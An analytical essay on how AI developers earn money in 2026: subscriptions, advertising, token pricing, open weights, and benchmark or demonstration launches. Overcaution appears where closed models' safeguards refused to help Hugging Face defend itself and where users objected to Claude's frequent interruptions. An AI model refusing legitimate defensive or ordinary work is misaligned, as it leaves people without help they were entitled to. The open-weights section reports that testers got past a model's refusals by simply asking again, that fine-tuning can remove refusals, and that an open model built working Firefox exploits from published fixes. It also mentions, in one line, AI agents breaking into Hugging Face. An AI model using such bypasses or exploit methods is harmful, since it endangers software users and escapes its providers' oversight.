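Advertising gives a developer some income from people who will never subscribe. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ChatGPT's advertising was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after its launch. The rate had reached $3 billion by December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. With more than a billion weekly users, that is still less than $3 a year per user. One $20-a-month subscriber brings in as much as about 80 people who only see advertisements.

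The table compares the two companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Business customers' share of revenue | About 80% (October 2025) | 40% (April 2026); more than half (November 2026) |
| Advertising, at an annual rate | None | $3 billion (December 2026) |
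| Forecast share of US internet users in 2026 | 5.4% | 36.6% |

The last row is a forecast by the research firm Emarketer, published in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic earns far more, though it has about a seventh of the reach.

OpenAI disputes the comparison. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's sales went through the online marketplaces of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which keep a share. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. In 2025 the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales, according to Business Standard. If both rates held in the third quarter, their share of Anthropic's revenue would be about $1.3 billion. The remaining $15.7 billion is still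 more than 1.5 times OpenAI's total.

The gap in losses is harder to interpret because an operating loss includes research and training as well as the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss therefore doesn't measure what its free users cost. It does show that the company, even with the largest audience in the industry, does not yet earn enough to cover its spending.

### OpenAI's turn to business customers

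In late 2025 Altman was promoting a partnership between the Sora video app and Disney, but by April 2026 OpenAI had dropped the app. Friar called the decision "a little heartbreaking" but said Sora was "not the main event right now", and that the company had to make sure its next model had enough computing power. OpenAI was making that model for what it called "high-value professional work".

Business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue rose from about 20% when Friar joined in 2024 to 40% by April, and she expected it to reach half by the end of the year. Brockman said on 4 November that business customers already accounted for most of the company's revenue, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

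Brockman admitted that the first two quarters of 2026 had been difficult. Even with Codex, OpenAI hardly featured when people discussed programming tools. He said annualised revenue (the current pace of sales projected over a full year) then grew by 70% in the third quarter, with the business portion doubling. He credited a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ChatGPT Work, an agent that does longer tasks using a customer's files and apps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* also credited aggressive price cuts, so the new model and agent don't explain the whole recovery.

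OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. People familiar with the matter, quoted by Hindustan Times, mostly blamed the weak launch of GPT-6.2.

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth had similarly slowed in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributed this to a "rough patch" in the practical quality of its models compared with those of its rivals. He also mentioned claims that business use dips in summer. Anthropic was also growing from a much larger base by then, and no company could have kept up the earlier rate for long.

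Even so, both cases support the claim that businesses pay for better models. They also show a weakness in the strategy, since a developer can lose its advantage within a quarter. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. Companies also consider more than quality. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 included stronger privacy protection for business users and safeguards that interrupted them less often. One founder whose company routes requests among models said that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of those interruptions.

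### From employees to employers

A consumer product can also lead to sales to companies. Hoffman (2026), in *AI is testing the oldest debate in business*, calls this B2C2B (business to consumer to business). Employees like a product so much that their companies have to buy it because people already use it. Her example is Microsoft, which started with consumers when IBM dominated office computing. Enough people liked its software that companies bought it wholesale. She considers this OpenAI's best argument, but she would still bet on companies that sell to businesses, because consumer markets tend to have "one winner and a graveyard of also-rans".

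There are some signs that people carry their AI habits from home to the office, as Altman predicted. Friar uses ChatGPT both for dinner recipes and for summarising her work emails, and Emarketer found that more than 60% of American AI users use the tools for work. In August 2026 OpenAI reported more than two million business customers, double the number a year earlier.

But OpenAI struggled for months to sell programming tools even though ChatGPT already had an enormous audience, so familiarity alone was not enough. By Brockman's own account, the recovery came after OpenAI had something better to sell. A familiar assistant may get a salesperson a meeting, but an engineering department can compare two coding agents on its own code in an afternoon. Familiarity probably counts for more in jobs where quality is harder to judge. OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, made a similar prediction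 in an April memo to staff. She granted that a focus on coding had given Anthropic "an early wedge" but claimed that OpenAI would have the structural advantage as AI spread beyond programmers.

Anthropic follows a similar route on a smaller scale, but the individual use that leads to a company sale is for work from the start. A programmer can begin using Claude Code with a $20 Claude subscription and then move to a $100 or $200 plan, and an employer can later buy seats for the whole team.

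### Falling prices

Selling by the token is risky because the price of a token keeps falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a developer earned $10.8 billion from a model one year, then cut its prices at that rate while usage stayed the same, it would earn about $830 million the next. To keep its revenue level, it would have to sell 13 times as much of the same ability or keep offering new abilities that people will pay more for.

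Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes the pressure on AI prices in 2026. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Opus 5.5. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow. If they do, models become commodities, which buyers choose on price because one is as good as another.

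So far, usage has grown fast enough to make up for the price cuts. Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI told investors that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased their use and that it could cut prices further, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

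The best evidence that customers will still pay more for a better model comes from Vercel, a platform for software developers. Downloadable models handled 13% of its text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customer spending on the platform. Developers seem to have sent routine work to cheap models and kept paying for an expensive one for more important work. The pattern may differ elsewhere, because Vercel's customers mostly build websites and apps and can switch models more easily than a bank can.

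A premium like this does not last long for any single model. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. The company has to keep producing new ones, and it has committed in advance to paying for the chips. According to Sacra, its commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026 come to $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so the danger isn't immediate. But the plan depends on usage continuing to grow faster than prices fall, and Anthropic must pay for most of the capacity either way.

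### Competing with one's own customers

A developer that sees which uses of its model succeed will be tempted to sell its own products for them. Spellbook, a contract-review startup, bought models from Anthropic. After Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Cursor, which now competes with Claude Code for customers, built its Composer 2.5 model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

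Losing customers like these can do serious damage. According to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers could cut their spending at any time. Its relationship with the cloud companies is equally awkward, because Amazon and Google resell Claude, own shares in Anthropic and supply its computing, but also offer their own models.

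A model's provider can also cut off a customer. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using its service to build competing products or train competing models. In 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to its API and restricted access for the coding company Windsurf after rumours that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, according to Schmalbach, who cites Wired. He thinks such terms are defensible, since no company wants to fund its competitors. They still make it risky to build a business on someone else's model, particularly in a field that the provider may later enter.

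These buyers are increasingly using the developer's own applications. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Anthropic's large customers used at least one of its applications as well as the platform through which it sells its models, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Anthropic is probably both serving its customers better and taking business from other companies that sell to them.

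### Keeping the best model in-house

Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026) that the best strategy depends on how many companies have a leading model. If one or two have a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup. If five or six are about equal, access becomes cheap, and the profit goes to those with the best products and the computing power to run them. A company with a narrow lead, as he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that nobody with an older model can match.

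He admitted that this would probably destroy the companies' API revenue just as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Altman rejected the idea in an interview that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, calling the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". OpenAI sells access to its models, so Altman has a commercial reason to say this, though he also had a commercial reason to leave the option open.

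Anthropic's accounts suggest that the plan would be very expensive. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, withholding each new model for half a year would put most of the income from outside developers at risk. Some of them would buy the company's own products instead, but others would switch to a competitor or to a downloadable model that had caught up. The plan makes sense only if the finished products can earn more than all the businesses that would otherwise build on the model, including those in fields the developer knows nothing about. Altman couldn't think of a product for GPT-3, and nobody can now list everything companies do with its successors. Anthropic already restricts its Mythos models to vetted customers, but it gives safety as the reason and still sells them.

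A developer can also favour its own products without withholding anything. Under the rules that Schmalbach describes, a Claude subscription covers interactive work in Anthropic's own applications. Someone who prefers another company's coding tool has to pay for extra usage or buy access through the API, even though the model is the same. For a programmer who runs agents all day, the price difference can be large, and a rival tool has to be good enough to justify it.

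## The case for publishing the weights

A company that builds on someone else's API depends on a supplier that can raise prices, retire the model, launch a competing product or restrict access, as happened to Windsurf. Publishing the weights ends that dependence, since users can run, study and adapt their own copies. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) calls this "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home".

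Supporters also make a political case. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it. With open weights, a hospital or a novelist can set different limits. Having a variety of models also protects against shared faults, since thousands of products built on one model may all fail in the same way.

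The developer gains too, because other companies pay for the chips that run the model. Seven firms offered Meta's Muse Spark Open through their APIs on the day it came out. A laboratory with few chips can reach far more people this way than it could by running the model itself.

Free weights also hurt competitors that sell access. If anyone can run a good-enough model for the cost of the computing, competitors can't charge much more for a similar one. Performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs about $0.40, according to a study by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported in Business Standard (2026). Mozilla credits much of the fall to open models, particularly Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek. Mozilla campaigns for open source, and better chips and methods would have lowered prices anyway, but a closed developer can keep less of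 the savings when a rival gives its model away.

In July 2026 the White House suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week, RedMonk reports. OpenAI and Google signed a day late. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software, which are worth more when good models are cheap.

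### How to earn money from something free

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon resells closed models, so he has an interest in the matter, but he raised a fair question. A company that publishes its weights has to make its money from something else it sells, and RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model".

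The most direct source of revenue is hosting. A developer can sell its model through its own API even though others may offer the same one, and it can give itself a head start by publishing the weights later. Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days, by RedMonk's count, while American ones have often taken a hundred or more. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for the end of the month. In the meantime, customers had to buy from Moonshot, whose traffic on Vercel's platform more than quadrupled that month.

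A developer's advantage shrinks once it publishes a model's weights, because other companies can then serve the model. Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* reports that American-headquartered companies serve 44% of the tokens that Chinese-built models process on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Under a permissive licence such as MIT, the models' Chinese developers earn nothing from that traffic.

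A developer can respond by tightening the licence or by publishing only a smaller model. For Qwen 3.8-Max, Alibaba published a version with 27 billion weights under the permissive Apache licence and put the 2.4-trillion-weight version under terms that restrict commercial use. Moonshot's licence for K3 is also stricter than the one for its predecessor, K2.

Companies with another large business can most easily justify publishing weights. Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Nvidia profits if free models lead people to buy more of its chips, and Alibaba profits if they lead people to rent its servers.

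| Developer | Weights it publishes | Main ways it can pay for them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | Its main models, under the MIT licence | Its own API |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen, with tighter terms on the largest model | Cloud computing and hosted models |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi | Its own API, licence terms and investors |
| Mistral (France) | Many of its models | Installing and running models for companies |
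| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling | Investors and a paid fine-tuning service |
| Allen Institute for AI (US) | OLMo, with its training data and code | Grants and donations, as a nonprofit |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron | Chips |
| Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer and one version of Muse Spark | Advertising |

Investors and governments also cover part of the cost. RedMonk points to China's $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund, which helps companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. RedMonk doubts that startups without a second business can keep publishing weights as training costs rise.

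OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models, published two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. That January, days after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Altman had told Reddit users he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. At the launch, the company said it wanted to serve developers who needed to run models on their own machines, and to give the world an American alternative to build on. Without these models, a customer that couldn't send its data to OpenAI would have used a Chinese model.

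OpenAI gave up little by publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141, while GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later, scores 150. That nine-point gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anyone who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it or use ChatGPT.

### Fees now or adoption later

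*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), a University of Florida paper, estimates what developers lose and gain by being open. It studies 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, from July 2023 to October 2025. It scores each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for its weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and ease of running, and measures adoption by counting how many developers on Hugging Face built on the model each month.

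In their account, openness costs a company fees and helps its imitators straight away. In return, more outsiders adopt the model, and their bug reports, training data and fine-tuning recipes improve the next one. The estimated relationship is roughly:

next model's quality = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × number of outside developers + an allowance for the new model's size

In Jamison and Yu's adoption data, a hundred more outside developers are associated with a gain of 0.05 in quality, measured from 0 to 1. That gain is large, since half of the observations score below 0.17. They find that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and conclude that companies are investing in later adoption. Only Alibaba showed a clear short-run return.

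The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each company chose the most profitable degree of openness. Jamison and Yu use this assumption to calculate how much future value would justify the choice, so they also count the effect of any other motive, such as prestige, state support or a wish to damage a competitor, as future value. The link between outside developers and quality is also statistically weak and comes from only 62 pairs of successive models. A safer conclusion is that fees alone don't explain why these companies publish weights.

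A second result helps explain which models developers publish. Openness raises adoption by an amount proportional to 6.45 − 14.92 × quality, so the benefit shrinks as models get better and disappears at a quality of about 0.43. The best model in the data scored 0.575. Jamison and Yu suspect that strong models are too big for most people to run themselves, so people rent them from a cloud company anyway. A developer near the frontier therefore benefits less from openness and gives up more in fees.

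### Meta's changes of course

In 2024, when Meta was publishing its Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". RedMonk found that Meta released the Llama 2 weights on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, and never released those of Behemoth, a larger model. In a July 2025 letter about superintelligence, Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, describing it as "not suitable for open sourcing".

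In August 2026 Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, under the Apache licence. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The more advanced Muse Wonder was still closed in December.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says it runs on two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. This is plausible, since the weights take about 816 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that allow "many developers" to use the model for free, so presumably some have to pay or ask permission.

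Meta said the October release would help bring "personal superintelligence to everyone" and support safety research. It also said the model met the thresholds in its safety framework and had received extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. That may be why version 1.2 was suitable for open release when the April model was not. Commercial reasons probably mattered as well. Meta now offers its own API for Muse models, and by October it had a stronger model to keep for itself, so it gave up less by releasing Spark's weights.

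### How far behind open models are

The case for open weights is much stronger if open models are nearly as good as closed ones. The latest general estimate, which Epoch AI reported in May 2026, is that open models lag by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly ahead of it. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with.

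Epoch AI says the true gap may be wider for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and the index leaves out closed models that laboratories have not released. The first problem looks serious. *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

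The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that put it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills. Epoch AI put it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. None of these figures shows open models steadily catching up. Epoch AI's general estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

Many buyers care less about how far open models lag behind closed ones than about whether a model is good enough for the job. RedMonk judges that AI became far more useful with the closed models of November 2025, and that open models reached that standard between April and the summer of 2026. It estimates that K3 costs about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which K3 roughly matched on one widely used index.

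### How much people use them

Open models process about 60% of tokens on OpenRouter but account for 26% of spending, according to Walker, an OpenRouter employee who used data up to late September 2026. An average token from a closed model therefore costs about four times as much as one from an open model.

Open models' share on Vercel has grown faster. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) put them at 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July. Their token share reached 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). By September, they had more than 71% of tokens and about 23% of spending, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

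The figures probably overstate open models' share of all AI use, because neither platform counts people using ChatGPT or Claude's own app, or companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both also miss people who run downloaded weights on private machines, which understates the share, though probably by less. Vercel's July figures count only four Chinese developers serving their own models, and leave out Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Vercel also values use at list prices rather than what customers paid.

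Tokens are also an awkward measure of adoption, because agents use so many of them. K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Moonshot's earlier K2.5. Heavy use by a few customers can look like wide adoption. In June, when open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

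The Vercel data give some support to the claim that open weights weaken companies that charge for access, but the effect is uneven. Google's share of tokens fell from 24% to 10.7% in July, with most of the loss going to DeepSeek, while Anthropic kept its large share of spending. So far, cheap open models have mostly replaced cheap closed ones. K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, were the first open models to take a meaningful share of the more expensive work.

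### Can a release be too dangerous to take back?

The strongest objection is that a developer cannot undo a release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) stresses that users can fine-tune away the model's refusals or train it in new dangerous skills, and the developer can't stop them. An attacker also has no reason to install a safer version, so a test before release can't establish how the model will behave afterwards.

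Openness usually makes ordinary software safer because more people look for and fix bugs. Seger and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI, since finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and computing, and fixes are often hard to make and to pass on to every copy. They thought the models of 2023 did not yet pose the most extreme risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, but expected that some later models would. They argued that developers should not open those models, "at least not initially".

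They proposed releasing such models in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and giving researchers and auditors special access in the meantime. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later, but until then it decides who may study the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that the safety measures on closed models make some research impossible, such as simulating abusive human behavior.

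Kapoor and colleagues agree that release is irreversible, but argue that this does not show how much harm it does. They ask about marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models and existing tools such as web search. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little if an encyclopedia does the same. They ask anyone assessing a danger to:

1. name the threat and who would carry it out;
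2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the added risk;
5. consider how easily new defences could meet it;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to existing technology. It found six incomplete, including the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues. The paper also judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use AI too. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to produce a particular person's likeness, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and victims had already been harmed.

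The two papers disagree less than their supporters often suggest. Much depends on the baseline for measuring added risk. If it includes every model already available for download, one more release of similar strength adds almost no risk, and each release makes the next easier to justify. Seger and colleagues are concerned about the whole sequence of releases, because no developer can take one back. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

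Their reassuring verdict on software flaws relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look weaker in 2026. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If open models match the April jumps at the same pace, defenders have only a few months to prepare, though AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will do so.

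AISI found little to stop misuse in the open models it tested. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. Price was no obstacle either. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 in tokens with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean the models would succeed against a well-protected company.

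In October, Epoch AI reported a more concrete danger. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, and it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only a single click from the victim. This threat differs from the one Kapoor and colleagues judged to be low risk, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Skilled attackers could do this before, and a closed model might do it too. The marginal risk comes from the lower cost and the lack of a provider able to notice the misuse.

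That summer also produced evidence for openness. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would have the better tools, but in this case the safeguards kept those tools from a defender.

Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks he overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release reportedly does not cover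 open models, which leaves each developer to decide whether to release them.

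## The case for leading with benchmarks and demonstrations

A developer can use benchmarks or demonstrations to announce what a model can do without letting anyone use it, so it can lead with them while the model is still too expensive or too dangerous to sell. Most big launches in 2026, however, combine benchmark scores and impressive demonstrations with an app or an API.

### What a result is worth without users

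Benchmark scores are useful because, when several developers run the same test, a bank choosing a supplier can compare a new model with older ones on the day it is released. Demonstrations are harder to compare, but people who have never heard of a benchmark understand what it means when a model beats a world champion.

Results also bring scientific credit, which helps a laboratory hire. DeepMind had no product when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. It was best known for a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels, and Google probably valued the people who wrote the program at least as much as the program itself. Investors notice results too. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with high scores on many benchmarks, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described this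 as just what the company would have wanted before selling shares to the public.

A developer can also publish results as a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattacks, but still published more than 240 pages of test results and safety findings in its *System Card* (2026). This was the first time it had done so for a model it was not putting on general sale. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to all its customers, so readers of the April document had some time to prepare.

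### From Go to protein structures

DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how much attention a demonstration could attract. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search procedure to try out sequences of moves. DeepMind had trained the networks on human games and then on games the program played against itself. In the second game, which it won, AlphaGo made a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen about once in 10,000 times.

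DeepMind never released AlphaGo. It retired the program in May 2017, after a win over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, but it published papers on how the system and its successor worked. Volunteers used those papers to train an open program called Leela Zero on their own computers, and professionals now study with programs of this kind. Go players benefited without DeepMind having to run a service for them, although other people had to redo the work.

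OpenAI demonstrated its system, OpenAI Five, on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The system lost two matches against professionals in August 2018, then beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. Both teams could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, because OpenAI had trained its system on only those. Developers set the conditions of their own demonstrations, and spectators can easily miss a restriction like this.

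After the match against OG, OpenAI let anyone play against the system for a few days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42. That match alone could not have shown how often the system would lose, or that ordinary teams could beat it.

OpenAI Five made no money, but OpenAI later used the algorithm that trained it, proximal policy optimisation, in ChatGPT's post-training. The algorithm changes a model's behaviour in small steps towards whatever earns a reward. For ChatGPT, the reward came from a model of human preferences instead of from winning games.

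AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, is a good example of a demonstration that led to wide use. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Entrants in CASP, a contest held since 1994, predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so no entrant can have seen the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and scientists generally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

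In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a free database of about 350,000 predicted protein shapes. A year later it expanded the database to more than 200 million. Biologists could now look up a protein without running a model. By October 2024, when Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, two million people had used AlphaFold, according to the Nobel committee. CASP had convinced scientists that the predictions were worth trusting, but AlphaFold reached that many users because DeepMind released the database.

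DeepMind was more cautious with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It described the model in *Nature* but withheld the code, and offered scientists a website that limited daily use and banned commercial use. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with the technology, so DeepMind had a commercial reason not to help competitors. Many researchers protested that they couldn't check or build on the work, and DeepMind published the code for academic use that November.

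### Mathematics with unreleased models

A proof suits this strategy unusually well because readers can check it without access to the model that found it. According to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

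On 8 September OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with two papers in number theory. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about class groups, which measure how far a number system is from having unique prime factorization. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) reports that a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

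These results are strong evidence of what AI can do but weaker evidence of what a customer can buy, since the models were internal and few customers could afford to run thousands of agents for days. For the same reason, outsiders can learn something from the results about the next generation of products that they can't learn from current products.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The signatories included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems to measure their models. They argued that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which takes time and depends on people working together.

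Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) summarises the signatories' more practical worries. If companies produce mathematical claims faster and faster, whether true or false, mathematicians will find it harder to check them, pick out the new methods and connect them to earlier work. A company that announces a solution before anyone can study it properly may also leave out people who deserve credit. The signatories thought AI could improve and speed up research, and did not reject its use.

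The Navier-Stokes result had already led to a dispute over credit. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published results on similar equations, also reached with the help of AI. According to The Straits Times, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem only after news of his work had spread, and that it copied the pair's approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

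More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). One of the two responses is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, writing under his own name. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, with computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for any one person to absorb. He said it might take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, but did not think this was necessarily a flaw. Tim Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, also explained publicly why he hadn't signed.

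Nguyen is probably right that mathematicians will adapt to proofs they didn't write. But his village would start work only after a company had announced the result and taken the credit, which is much of what the medallists object to. Leading with demonstrations rewards whoever announces first, and patiently explaining a proof does little to help a launch.

### How a benchmark launch works

Commercial model launches usually rely more on benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes a typical comparison table, which covers 14 tests of coding, science, office work and other skills.

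The new Anthropic models lead on nearly all 14 tests in the table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on one, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%, and has no score on seven others. Including a loss makes the table more believable, but a company can choose among hundreds of benchmarks and has little reason to include many where its model trails.

Recent models let users choose how much they reason before answering. Fable 5 had five effort levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. On the coding test FrontierCode, Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 at xhigh, which scored 49.1%, with Carbon at medium, which scored 41.1%. Anthropic marked both settings in the table, but a reader in a hurry sees only the eight-point lead.

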